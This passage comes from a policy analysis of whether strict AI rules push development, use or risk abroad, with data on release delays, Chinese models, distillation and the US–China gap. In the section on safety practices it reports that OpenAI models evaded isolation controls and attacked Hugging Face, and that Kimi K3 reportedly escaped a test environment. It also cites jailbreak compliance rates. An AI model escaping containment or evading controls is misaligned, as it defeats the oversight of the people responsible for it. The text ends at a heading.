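Even if data centres and headquarters stay where they are, a company can respond to a rule by not selling its product where the rule applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how often this has happened across 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether the company released each model in the EU and the UK at the same time as in the United States. If it did not, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

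The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The dataset contains 68 such cases, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than models that handle text. Meta, which has a lot of its users' personal data, delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Because the EU and UK have similar data protection laws, GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower legal guidance in the EU.

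These judgements depend partly on what companies chose to disclose. A company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator, particularly if it is campaigning to change the law. GovAI's count of 56 is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than a neutral estimate. Still, the larger number of delays in the EU than in the UK suggests that enforcement had an effect.

The delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They released some other models only to selected organisations, mainly because untrusted users could misuse them.

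GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of the delays. Most of the releases came too early for a fair test. The Act's rules on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

### What a late release shows

European customers lose some benefit when a model is released late. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But a delayed release doesn't show that any development moved, because the company has already trained the model, usually in the United States.

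The amount of use lost is also easy to exaggerate. The longest delay GovAI reports for a model that was then the world's best is 71 days, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. That delay affected only Anthropic's own website, which was not yet open to users in the EU. European software developers could build products with the model from the same day as Americans. The leading model was never delayed in the UK.

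GovAI's data supply some of the evidence missing from the argument that foreign rules help China. ITIF named only one delayed Western product, while GovAI counts dozens of delays. Neither identifies a Chinese product that replaced a delayed Western one. Open-weight models are the most likely candidates. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. A European company that wanted to run such a model on its own servers could have downloaded one from the Chinese company Alibaba instead.

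Data protection law restricts Chinese suppliers too. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's model could still run it privately. Such a rule may therefore push customers away from services a regulator can supervise and towards models it can't.

Researchers could test this by checking whether use of Chinese models grew faster among French businesses than British ones while a Western model was available in Britain but not in France.

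### After the AI Act became enforceable

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the Act keeps models out of Europe, the effect should appear in releases after that date. Four months is a short time to look for it, and companies may be waiting to see how strictly the Commission uses its powers. The Commission's evaluation unit began with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

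With so few officials, companies may find it easier to stay and comply badly than to leave. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of the data they trained their models on. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that some published summaries were too vague for readers to tell which models they covered. Poor compliance like this adds little safety, even though it causes no leakage.

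Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. If so, a company that keeps a model off the market would lose its European sales and might still have to comply with the Act.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Customers have moved more than AI companies or computing have. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

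IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the lawmakers found about companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

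The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives three reasons for this: the models are cheap, companies can customise them, and they perform almost as well as the best American ones. It adds that no American open-weight model matches their combination of price and performance. American safety rules caused none of this. Chinese policy partly explains the low prices, since the chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing.

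Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the investigators chose them because they used Chinese models. The chairmen also want Congress to pay for an American alternative, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. But their account of why companies switched is believable because it matches what the companies would have wanted anyway. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, likewise told Smalley that companies ignore security and safety to get lower initial costs (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

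American caution may still have contributed indirectly to the switch to Chinese open-weight models. American developers keep most of their best models closed, partly because they can charge for access and partly because they can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. If caution explains part of the shortage of good American open-weight models, part of the switch is leakage from voluntary restraint.

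A law that stopped American companies from releasing capable open-weight models would probably shift much more business abroad. Customers who wanted to run a model on their own servers would have only foreign suppliers left, and could switch to them easily. The argument against unilateral restraint applies better to such a law than to any other AI rule now under discussion.

Even so, little dangerous activity moves when a customer switches. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. If a company moves 1,000 tasks a day from a paid American model to a free Chinese one, the leakage rate for use is 1, but the Chinese developer earns nothing from the switch. The American developer loses income that it might have spent on safety or speed. The Chinese developer gains a reputation, some influence over which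 tools programmers learn, and perhaps income later, because new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The harm from the switch depends mainly on what the model is used for. A model that summarises complaints about rental flats can do little damage. A freely available model that helps people break into computer systems is much more worrying, but criminals can download it whether or not American businesses use it.

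Switching is also easier in some parts of a business than in others. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system, but it could stop using most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Customers who can switch that quickly can also return if an American company offers something better or cheaper, so American developers have less reason to worry about losing them.

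### The withdrawal of June 2026

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the closest thing to an experiment on customers. Both went offline on 12 June 2026 and returned on 1 July, but Columbus Global's *The AI gating regime* reports that the Commerce Department had already restored Mythos 5 to about a hundred vetted American organisations in late June.

If many customers had switched to Chinese models during those 19 days and stayed with them, the argument against restraint would have the documented case it lacks. Showing this would require daily figures on what Fable 5's users did before, during and after the withdrawal, and similar figures for another developer's customers. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many companies' models, record this kind of switching, but their users have already chosen to make switching easy and are probably readier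 to switch than most customers.

Even with good figures, the episode would be hard to interpret. Anthropic withdrew only its two best models, so customers could fall back on its older ones. OpenAI had limited its newest model to a vetted list at the government's request, so the most obvious American replacement was not generally available. And if DoorDash's estimate of six months is typical, 19 days is too short for a business to replace a model built deeply into its systems. A small amount of switching would therefore be weak evidence of what customers would do under a permanent rule, while a large amount would be stronger evidence because it would have happened despite these obstacles.

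Governments reacted quickly. European politicians had often worried that they would lose access to American models because of their own rules, but this time an American restriction was the cause. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Austria wanted the EU to consider hosting the company. The EU has stricter AI rules than the United States, so this would not have been a move to a less careful place. Redwood Research's argument suggests that Anthropic could not have accepted such an offer.

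The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). GovAI now thinks American national security policy may be a bigger obstacle than European regulation to Europeans who want the most capable models. Governments that cannot rely on American suppliers have a reason to fund their own, much as American limits on stem cell funding encouraged investment in other countries. They could also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off once they have been downloaded.

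## How careful the rival countries are, and how far they follow the leader

Losing customers, engineers or data centres to China makes the world less safe only if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones or if China would do more harm with a lead in AI. On paper, at least, China does not look careless, since it had binding rules on AI years before the EU did, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

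### What China's rules require

The Chinese government issued rules for recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and for deepfakes a year later. It proposed rules for generative AI less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and these took effect in August 2023. Under their main requirement, described in law professor Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a company whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. This amounts to a licence to launch a chatbot, which no other country required when Zhang wrote in 2024.

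In February 2024 a national standards committee published a technical document setting out what companies have to check. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The list of risks begins with political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, then covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy.

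In China, a company that finds illegal output after launching a model must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also describes newer Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI that imitates people.

Chinese officials act quickly when they are worried about information. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer ChatGPT. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on their orders.

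The binding rules have much less to do with the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. The 31 risks do not include helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping from a test environment. The 2023 rules also exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which suggests binding rules on these dangers are possible.

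### Strict rules or lenient ones?

Supporters of regulation can point out that Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones even though they need official approval to launch. On this view, money, talent and computing power decide who leads, and safety rules matter little. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says China has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States (*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026). That shortage probably holds Chinese companies back far more than the test questions their models must pass for approval.

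Zhang thinks China's AI rules are much more lenient than they look, and that they give the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrict them severely. A weak economy and American limits on chip sales have made it even less willing to do so. Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but warns that regulators could fall behind the technology and that accidents or even disasters could follow.

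Both accounts are partly right, because the state is strict about political speech and lenient about much else. But the more lenient the rules are, the less we can infer from China's progress about how much strict rules would slow a country down. A developer that has to teach its chatbot to avoid certain political subjects can still train its next model on schedule. China's experience therefore supports the claim that a country can require approval before launch and remain competitive, but it provides very little evidence about what a country would lose from the kind of slowdown Amodei wants.

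Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government also punished its largest technology companies so suddenly that it frightened investors away from the industry. China's leaders were willing to accept heavy economic losses when they thought companies had become too powerful. If they saw advanced AI as a threat to their control, they might restrain it faster than Congress could.

### Tests of safeguards

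In tests, some Chinese models have refused harmful requests far less often than American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls on China, cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons far less often than leading American models did.

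Anthropic competes with these companies, and CAISI belongs to a rival government, but British testers have found something similar. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its tests on simulated computer networks. Moonshot's newest open-weight model attempted every hacking task it was given, without a jailbreak. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

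Much of this difference in safeguards comes from releasing the weights, which an American company could also do. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Most of the best American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open, so comparing the countries partly means comparing open models with closed ones. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models closed. If they continue, the difference may shrink without any change in the law.

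American policy has a gap here too, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Weak safeguards also do less harm when the model is less capable. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking tasks, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This protection is temporary, because within months an open-weight model reaches the level that only closed models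 had before, and anyone can then use that ability without the closed developers' safeguards.

### Safety practices and incidents

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than American ones. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The leading American developers publish test results as well as the safety frameworks that California now requires. Chinese laboratories may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't check those tests.

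The incidents of 2026 make American developers look less careful than their published frameworks suggest. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July first got around controls that were supposed to isolate them during internal tests. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside organisations. In August, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported an American security firm's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment.

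In September, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). Chinese projects may well run those risks, but after the summer's incidents it is hard to accept that US companies are carefully preventing them.

We can't tell from these incidents which country's developers are more careful. American companies run more capable agents, which are better able to break out, and they have disclosed several failures themselves. The small number of reported incidents inside Chinese laboratories could mean either that accidents there are rare or that they are kept quiet.

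Chinese models have also helped with defence. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Critics reply that attackers can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can replace its defences.

### How large relative harm might be

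The value of *r* varies across these dangers. For most business uses it is close to 1, because nobody asks the model for anything dangerous.

For help with hacking or weapons, *r* is probably well above 1. Taken at face value, the CAISI figures imply that a malicious request is about 12 times as likely to succeed with the Chinese model (94 / 8 ≈ 12). If that model's help is only about 42 percent as useful, which is the ratio of the two hacking scores in Shen's report, relative harm is

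*r* ≈ 12 × 0.42 ≈ 5

If *r* is 5, a rule that shifted this kind of use to Chinese models would backfire if the leakage rate were above 20 percent. But 5 is only an illustration, because the two tests covered different Chinese models a year apart. They also measured what models do in a laboratory, not how much crime follows. A determined criminal can try several jailbreaks on an American model, which would lower *r*. A Chinese model with equal hacking ability would raise it to 12. A range from 2 to 10 seems reasonable.

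A high *r* matters only for harmful use that the restraint causes, and criminals can already download Chinese models. The danger would grow if American restraint led a Chinese company to release a more capable open-weight model than it otherwise would have, or to release it sooner.

*r* is most uncertain for loss of control. Chinese developers publish fewer tests and may have less money to spend on safety, which suggests that *r* is above 1 for equally capable systems. Their current systems are less capable, which may make them less dangerous, so *r* could be below 1 today. If *r* is between 1 and 2 for equally capable systems, American restraint would reduce this risk as long as less than half of the restrained work reappeared in China. But *r* could also be much higher, because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how they would handle a system as capable as the one that attacked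 Hugging Face.

None of these values covers what a government might do with AI that works as intended. Anthropic is concerned about automated repression and Amodei about AI-driven drones, and both would be dangers even if every Chinese model passed every safety test. These concerns are about which country leads, so they count against American restraint only if it would let China catch up.

### How progress crosses borders

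Part of Chinese developers' present pace comes from American work, but people who warn that China would overtake a slower United States usually assume that this pace would continue. Developers everywhere read the same published research, and they can download and study each other's open-weight models. American laboratories also benefit from Chinese work. According to *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, Chinese laboratories have invented several techniques that American ones now use in the basic design of their models.

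Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model too. The developer sends the stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

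A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The American model solves a hard problem once, and the Chinese team can use the solution as often as it likes. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer still needs chips to train its own model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

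The practice has spread beyond universities. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) says Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Chinese developers also use American models as tools. According to American security agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding assistant to write and check its software. Using the models this way speeds up a developer's work even if the developer never trains on their output.

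### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. It said they had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through middlemen, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

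China had already defended distillation in July, when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu. According to an American official, the Chinese side called the practice a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

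People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a reason to slant their answers, since Washington wants to justify new restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

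The dates in the agencies' account suggest that "critical core" is too strong for at least some models. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and because of the 19-day withdrawal it had been generally available for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine Kimi K3, but probably not for most of the training, which takes much longer for such a large model.

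The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the first version of R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. Earlier American models may still have helped a great deal, and the agencies may have evidence they did not publish. But distillation seems more likely to have helped Chinese developers finish their models faster than to have replaced their own research.

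### How far behind China is

In June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Independent estimates are similar or a little lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index and calculates how long Chinese models took to match the best American ones. Epoch AI and AISI have both compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is a useful guide to the gap between the countries because the leading open-weight models in these tests were mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's newest result is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

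| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, general ability, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Closed and open-weight models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Closed and open-weight models, hacking, late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
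| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking, December 2026 | about 4 months between releases |

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. In Moonshot's own published results for 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Stanford figure of 2.7 percent, also reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), makes the countries look almost level. But in the joint hacking test, the best American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3. If progress speeds up, a four-month lead will also represent a larger difference in ability.

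All these estimates compare only released models. American companies have held back some of their strongest, which makes the true American lead larger than the table shows, though Chinese companies may be doing the same. Bauschard adds that a country can lead in models and still trail in factories, robots or energy, which may matter more in a war than a few months' lead in software.

### Would a slower leader slow China?

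The analysis that cites Sheehan compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. *America First* similarly argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models, they may race to keep up without being able to take the lead when the Americans slow down. In that case, an American slowdown might do nearly as much as a treaty and take effect much sooner. The newsletter calls this speculation.

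The comparison leaves out the delay before followers slow down. A developer six months behind the United States still has six months of American progress to copy, so it can keep its old pace for a while after the leader slows.

Suppose China starts six months behind the United States, which then works at half speed for a year. The table gives each country's ability in months of progress at the old pace, with the American starting level set at 0. It compares a China that works independently with one that only copies and reaches each American level six months later.

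| | United States | China, working independently | China, only copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| After a year without a slowdown | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| After a year with American progress at half speed | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If China works independently, it draws level with the United States by the end of the year, or finishes two months ahead if it started only four months behind. If China only copies, it never overtakes. In that case, the United States makes six months' less progress than it would have and China makes three months' less, so the leakage rate for progress is −3 / 6, or −0.5. If the United States stayed at half speed for a second year, the rate for that year would be −1, because both countries would be moving at the same pace.

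Real Chinese developers fall between these extremes, and nobody has measured where. They do their own research, so they would not stop when they ran out of American work to copy. The main reply to the speedboat argument is that a follower who catches up can then lead. Amodei accepts this, and he argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. But a Chinese developer at the front would have to make discoveries itself, with far less computing power than its American rivals, so it would probably advance more slowly than it did as a follower. Amodei's limit is therefore probably too strict if it depends on China keeping its present pace, but it is sensible for a government that can't tell how much of that pace comes from copying American work.

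Hansen wants Congress to outlaw distillation and the government to put the Chinese laboratories involved on a trade blacklist, which would give American companies more time to develop AI safely. If this worked, China would progress more slowly and the American lead would grow. But Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China. A government that wants to slow both countries therefore has to choose between a longer lead and a rival whose progress depends more on its own.

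American companies could also slow their releases without slowing their research. *America First* suggests that this would preserve the American lead and give Chinese developers less to copy. Slower releases would help against misuse by the public, but not against the danger that worries Amodei most, because a model can escape before it is released. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

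Successful limits on distillation would provide better evidence. They would let researchers estimate how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models that were already public, a question raised in *America First*. The agencies' advisory lists the skills that each Chinese company copied, such as coding and mathematics. If American companies cut off access on a known date, researchers could check whether Chinese models then improved more slowly at those skills than at others. A large difference would support the speedboat argument, while no difference would suggest that Chinese developers could keep improving their models without the Americans.

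## How strict countries reach conduct beyond their borders

A country can influence developers it doesn't govern by cutting off distillation. Governments also negotiate, withhold important supplies from rivals, and set conditions for foreigners who want to sell to their customers or use their ports. These conditions mainly lower relative harm, *r*, because they make foreign activity safer. Withholding supplies lowers the leakage rate, *L*, because rivals can't easily replace what the restrained country gives up.

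### Rules that spread through markets

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can raise standards as well as lower them. California has set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States since the 1960s. Its market was too large for carmakers to abandon, and once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Other states copied California, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to about the same level. Vogel named this the California effect. It counters a race to the bottom because a company that has already paid to meet a strict rule gains if its competitors have to meet it too.

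California could do this only because federal law let it set its own limits. In 2025 Congress voted to withdraw that permission for the state's newest car rules, and California challenged the vote in court.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how companies often follow EU rules in other countries, even without a treaty, because running one version of a business costs less than running two. Bradford gives five conditions for this, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

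| Bradford's condition | Why it matters | Does frontier AI in the EU meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Leaving would cost companies too much | Yes, with about 450 million fairly rich consumers |
| Capacity to enforce | Companies can ignore rules that nobody checks | Doubtful, since the evaluation unit began with 36 staff |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others | Yes, on paper |
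| A target that can't move | Consumers stay where they are, but capital doesn't | Yes for sales, no for training |
| Indivisibility | The company can't cheaply follow the rule in one market only | Yes for training, often no for filters and release dates |

EU rules on electronics clearly succeeded in changing production abroad. In July 2006 the EU restricted lead, mercury and four other hazardous substances in most new electrical goods. Manufacturers sell the same circuit boards everywhere and share suppliers, so they switched to lead-free solder for most consumer products worldwide. China and South Korea later adopted similar restrictions.

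The EU tried and failed to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. From January 2012 it required every airline to hold permits for the emissions from the whole of any flight into or out of Europe, including the part over other countries. China told its airlines not to take part, and Airbus warned that Chinese orders for its aircraft were at risk. Congress gave the US government power to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge on flights to and from other continents before any airline had to pay it. Europe had the market size that Bradford's theory requires, but foreign governments saw the rule as an attempt to govern conduct outside Europe, and they could retaliate.

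### Products and processes

A product rule governs what may be sold in a market, and a process rule governs how something is made, wherever it is sold. Product rules spread to other countries more easily. A customs officer can test a toy for lead but can't tell by looking at a shirt whether the factory that dyed it polluted a river. A manufacturer can also run a careful factory for strict customers and a careless one for everybody else.

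Trade law has also made it harder for countries to regulate conduct abroad. In 1991 a trade panel objected to an American ban on Mexican tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins. Ten years later the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted American limits on shrimp imports from countries whose boats didn't protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had let those countries use their own methods if they were equally effective.

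Rules about how goods are made do sometimes spread through trade. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash studied 90 developing countries in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009) and found that countries exporting to places with strong labour rights tended to have stronger labour laws. The association was weaker for how employers treated workers in practice, which is harder for importing countries to observe.

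Rules on AI training are process rules, which are usually hard to apply to work done abroad. The EU's AI Act partly gets around this by attaching the rules to the sale of the product. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must meet duties about how it built the model, even if it did all the work in Texas. Because a developer trains each model once and then copies it, American customers get the same carefully trained model if the developer trains it carefully for Europe.

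Safety measures that come after training are much easier to vary by country. A company can filter answers more strictly in one country or release a model there later. Facebook similarly separated users by region in 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect. It changed its terms to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to the American company, which put those users out of the law's reach.

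Market access also gives the EU little influence over a Chinese developer with no European customers. It is unclear whether that influence extends to a model that an American company uses only internally, although Andrš thinks it may.

### Have the EU's AI rules changed conduct elsewhere?

There is a little evidence of a Brussels effect so far. Anyone in the world can read the summaries of training data that the Act requires, though some are vague. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's code of practice, which asks developers of the most capable models for safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI also asked California to accept compliance with the code, which suggests that companies would rather prepare one set of documents than several.

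However, most of this conduct began before the rules did. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The code may have stopped these companies from abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it. No developer has publicly described training a model differently because of the Act. The incident reports that companies must now send the Commission could provide better evidence if they led to changes in models that Americans also use.

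Other governments also put pressure on strict regulators. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American companies, and that November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. As with the airlines, a large market helps a regulator apply its rules abroad only if other governments tolerate them.

### Inspecting ships and rating regulators

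Countries enforce safety standards on foreign ships by inspecting them in port. Under the Paris MoU, European countries and Canada share a database that scores each ship's risk from its age, type, owner, flag and past inspections. Inspectors check riskier ships more often. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and a ship that keeps failing inspections can lose access to every port in the region. A ship that trades with Europe is therefore still subject to safety standards even if it flies a flag of convenience.

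Cariou, Mejia and Wolff measured the effect of inspections in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), using Swedish data from 1996 to 2001. Inspectors found about 63 percent fewer faults the next time they examined a ship. Inspections may not have caused the whole drop, because a ship inspected at its worst will usually be in better condition later, and the worst ships may not have come back.

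Other regions have similar agreements, but they don't all inspect as thoroughly, so an owner can also send a bad ship to a region with laxer ports. European waters then become safer while some of the danger moves elsewhere.

The United States uses a different method for airlines. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators instead of inspecting every foreign airline. Its staff check whether a country's laws, inspectors and licensing meet international standards. If they don't, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. Until the regulator improves, the country's airlines can't add American routes, and their American partners can't sell seats on their flights. Because the same regulator also oversees flights within the country, improving it makes those flights safer too.

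How quickly a country responds seems to depend on how much it wants access to the American market. India, downgraded in January 2014, regained the top rating in about 14 months. Mexico took 28 months, and changed its aviation law while American airlines could expand on routes where Mexican airlines could not. Thailand, downgraded in December 2015, took more than nine years. Its national airline had ended its last American route two months before the downgrade, so Thailand had less to lose.

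Three countries are too few to prove the pattern, and fatal crashes are too rare to show clearly how many lives the ratings save. A similar system for AI would admit models only from countries with a competent regulator. It would put little pressure on a developer that sells nothing in the country issuing the ratings, and could not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

### Reciprocity between bank regulators

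In the British study of bank lending, leakage occurred because foreign branches followed their home countries' capital rules. Since the financial crisis, regulators have closed part of that gap through reciprocity. When credit is growing dangerously fast, a country can temporarily require banks to hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer. Other countries' regulators then apply the same requirement to their own banks' loans in that country, up to 2.5 percent of the loans' risk-weighted value.

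Each bank holds an average of the rates in the countries where it lends. Suppose a German bank makes 20 percent of its risk-weighted loans in Britain, where the rate is 2 percent, and 80 percent in Germany, where it is 0.75 percent. Its requirement is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.75% = 1%

Under reciprocity, the German regulator enforces the British rate on a German bank's London branch, so a British borrower can no longer avoid that rate by borrowing from the branch. The effect on leakage is hard to measure because countries introduced reciprocity along with many other reforms after the crisis.

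Automatic reciprocity wouldn't have stopped the leakage that Aiyar and colleagues found, because it doesn't cover requirements that a regulator sets bank by bank. It also doesn't cover investment funds that lend to businesses, or companies that sell bonds directly to investors. And it works only because regulators trust one another to enforce the rate, and American and Chinese AI regulators don't have that trust.

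### Charging for carbon at the border

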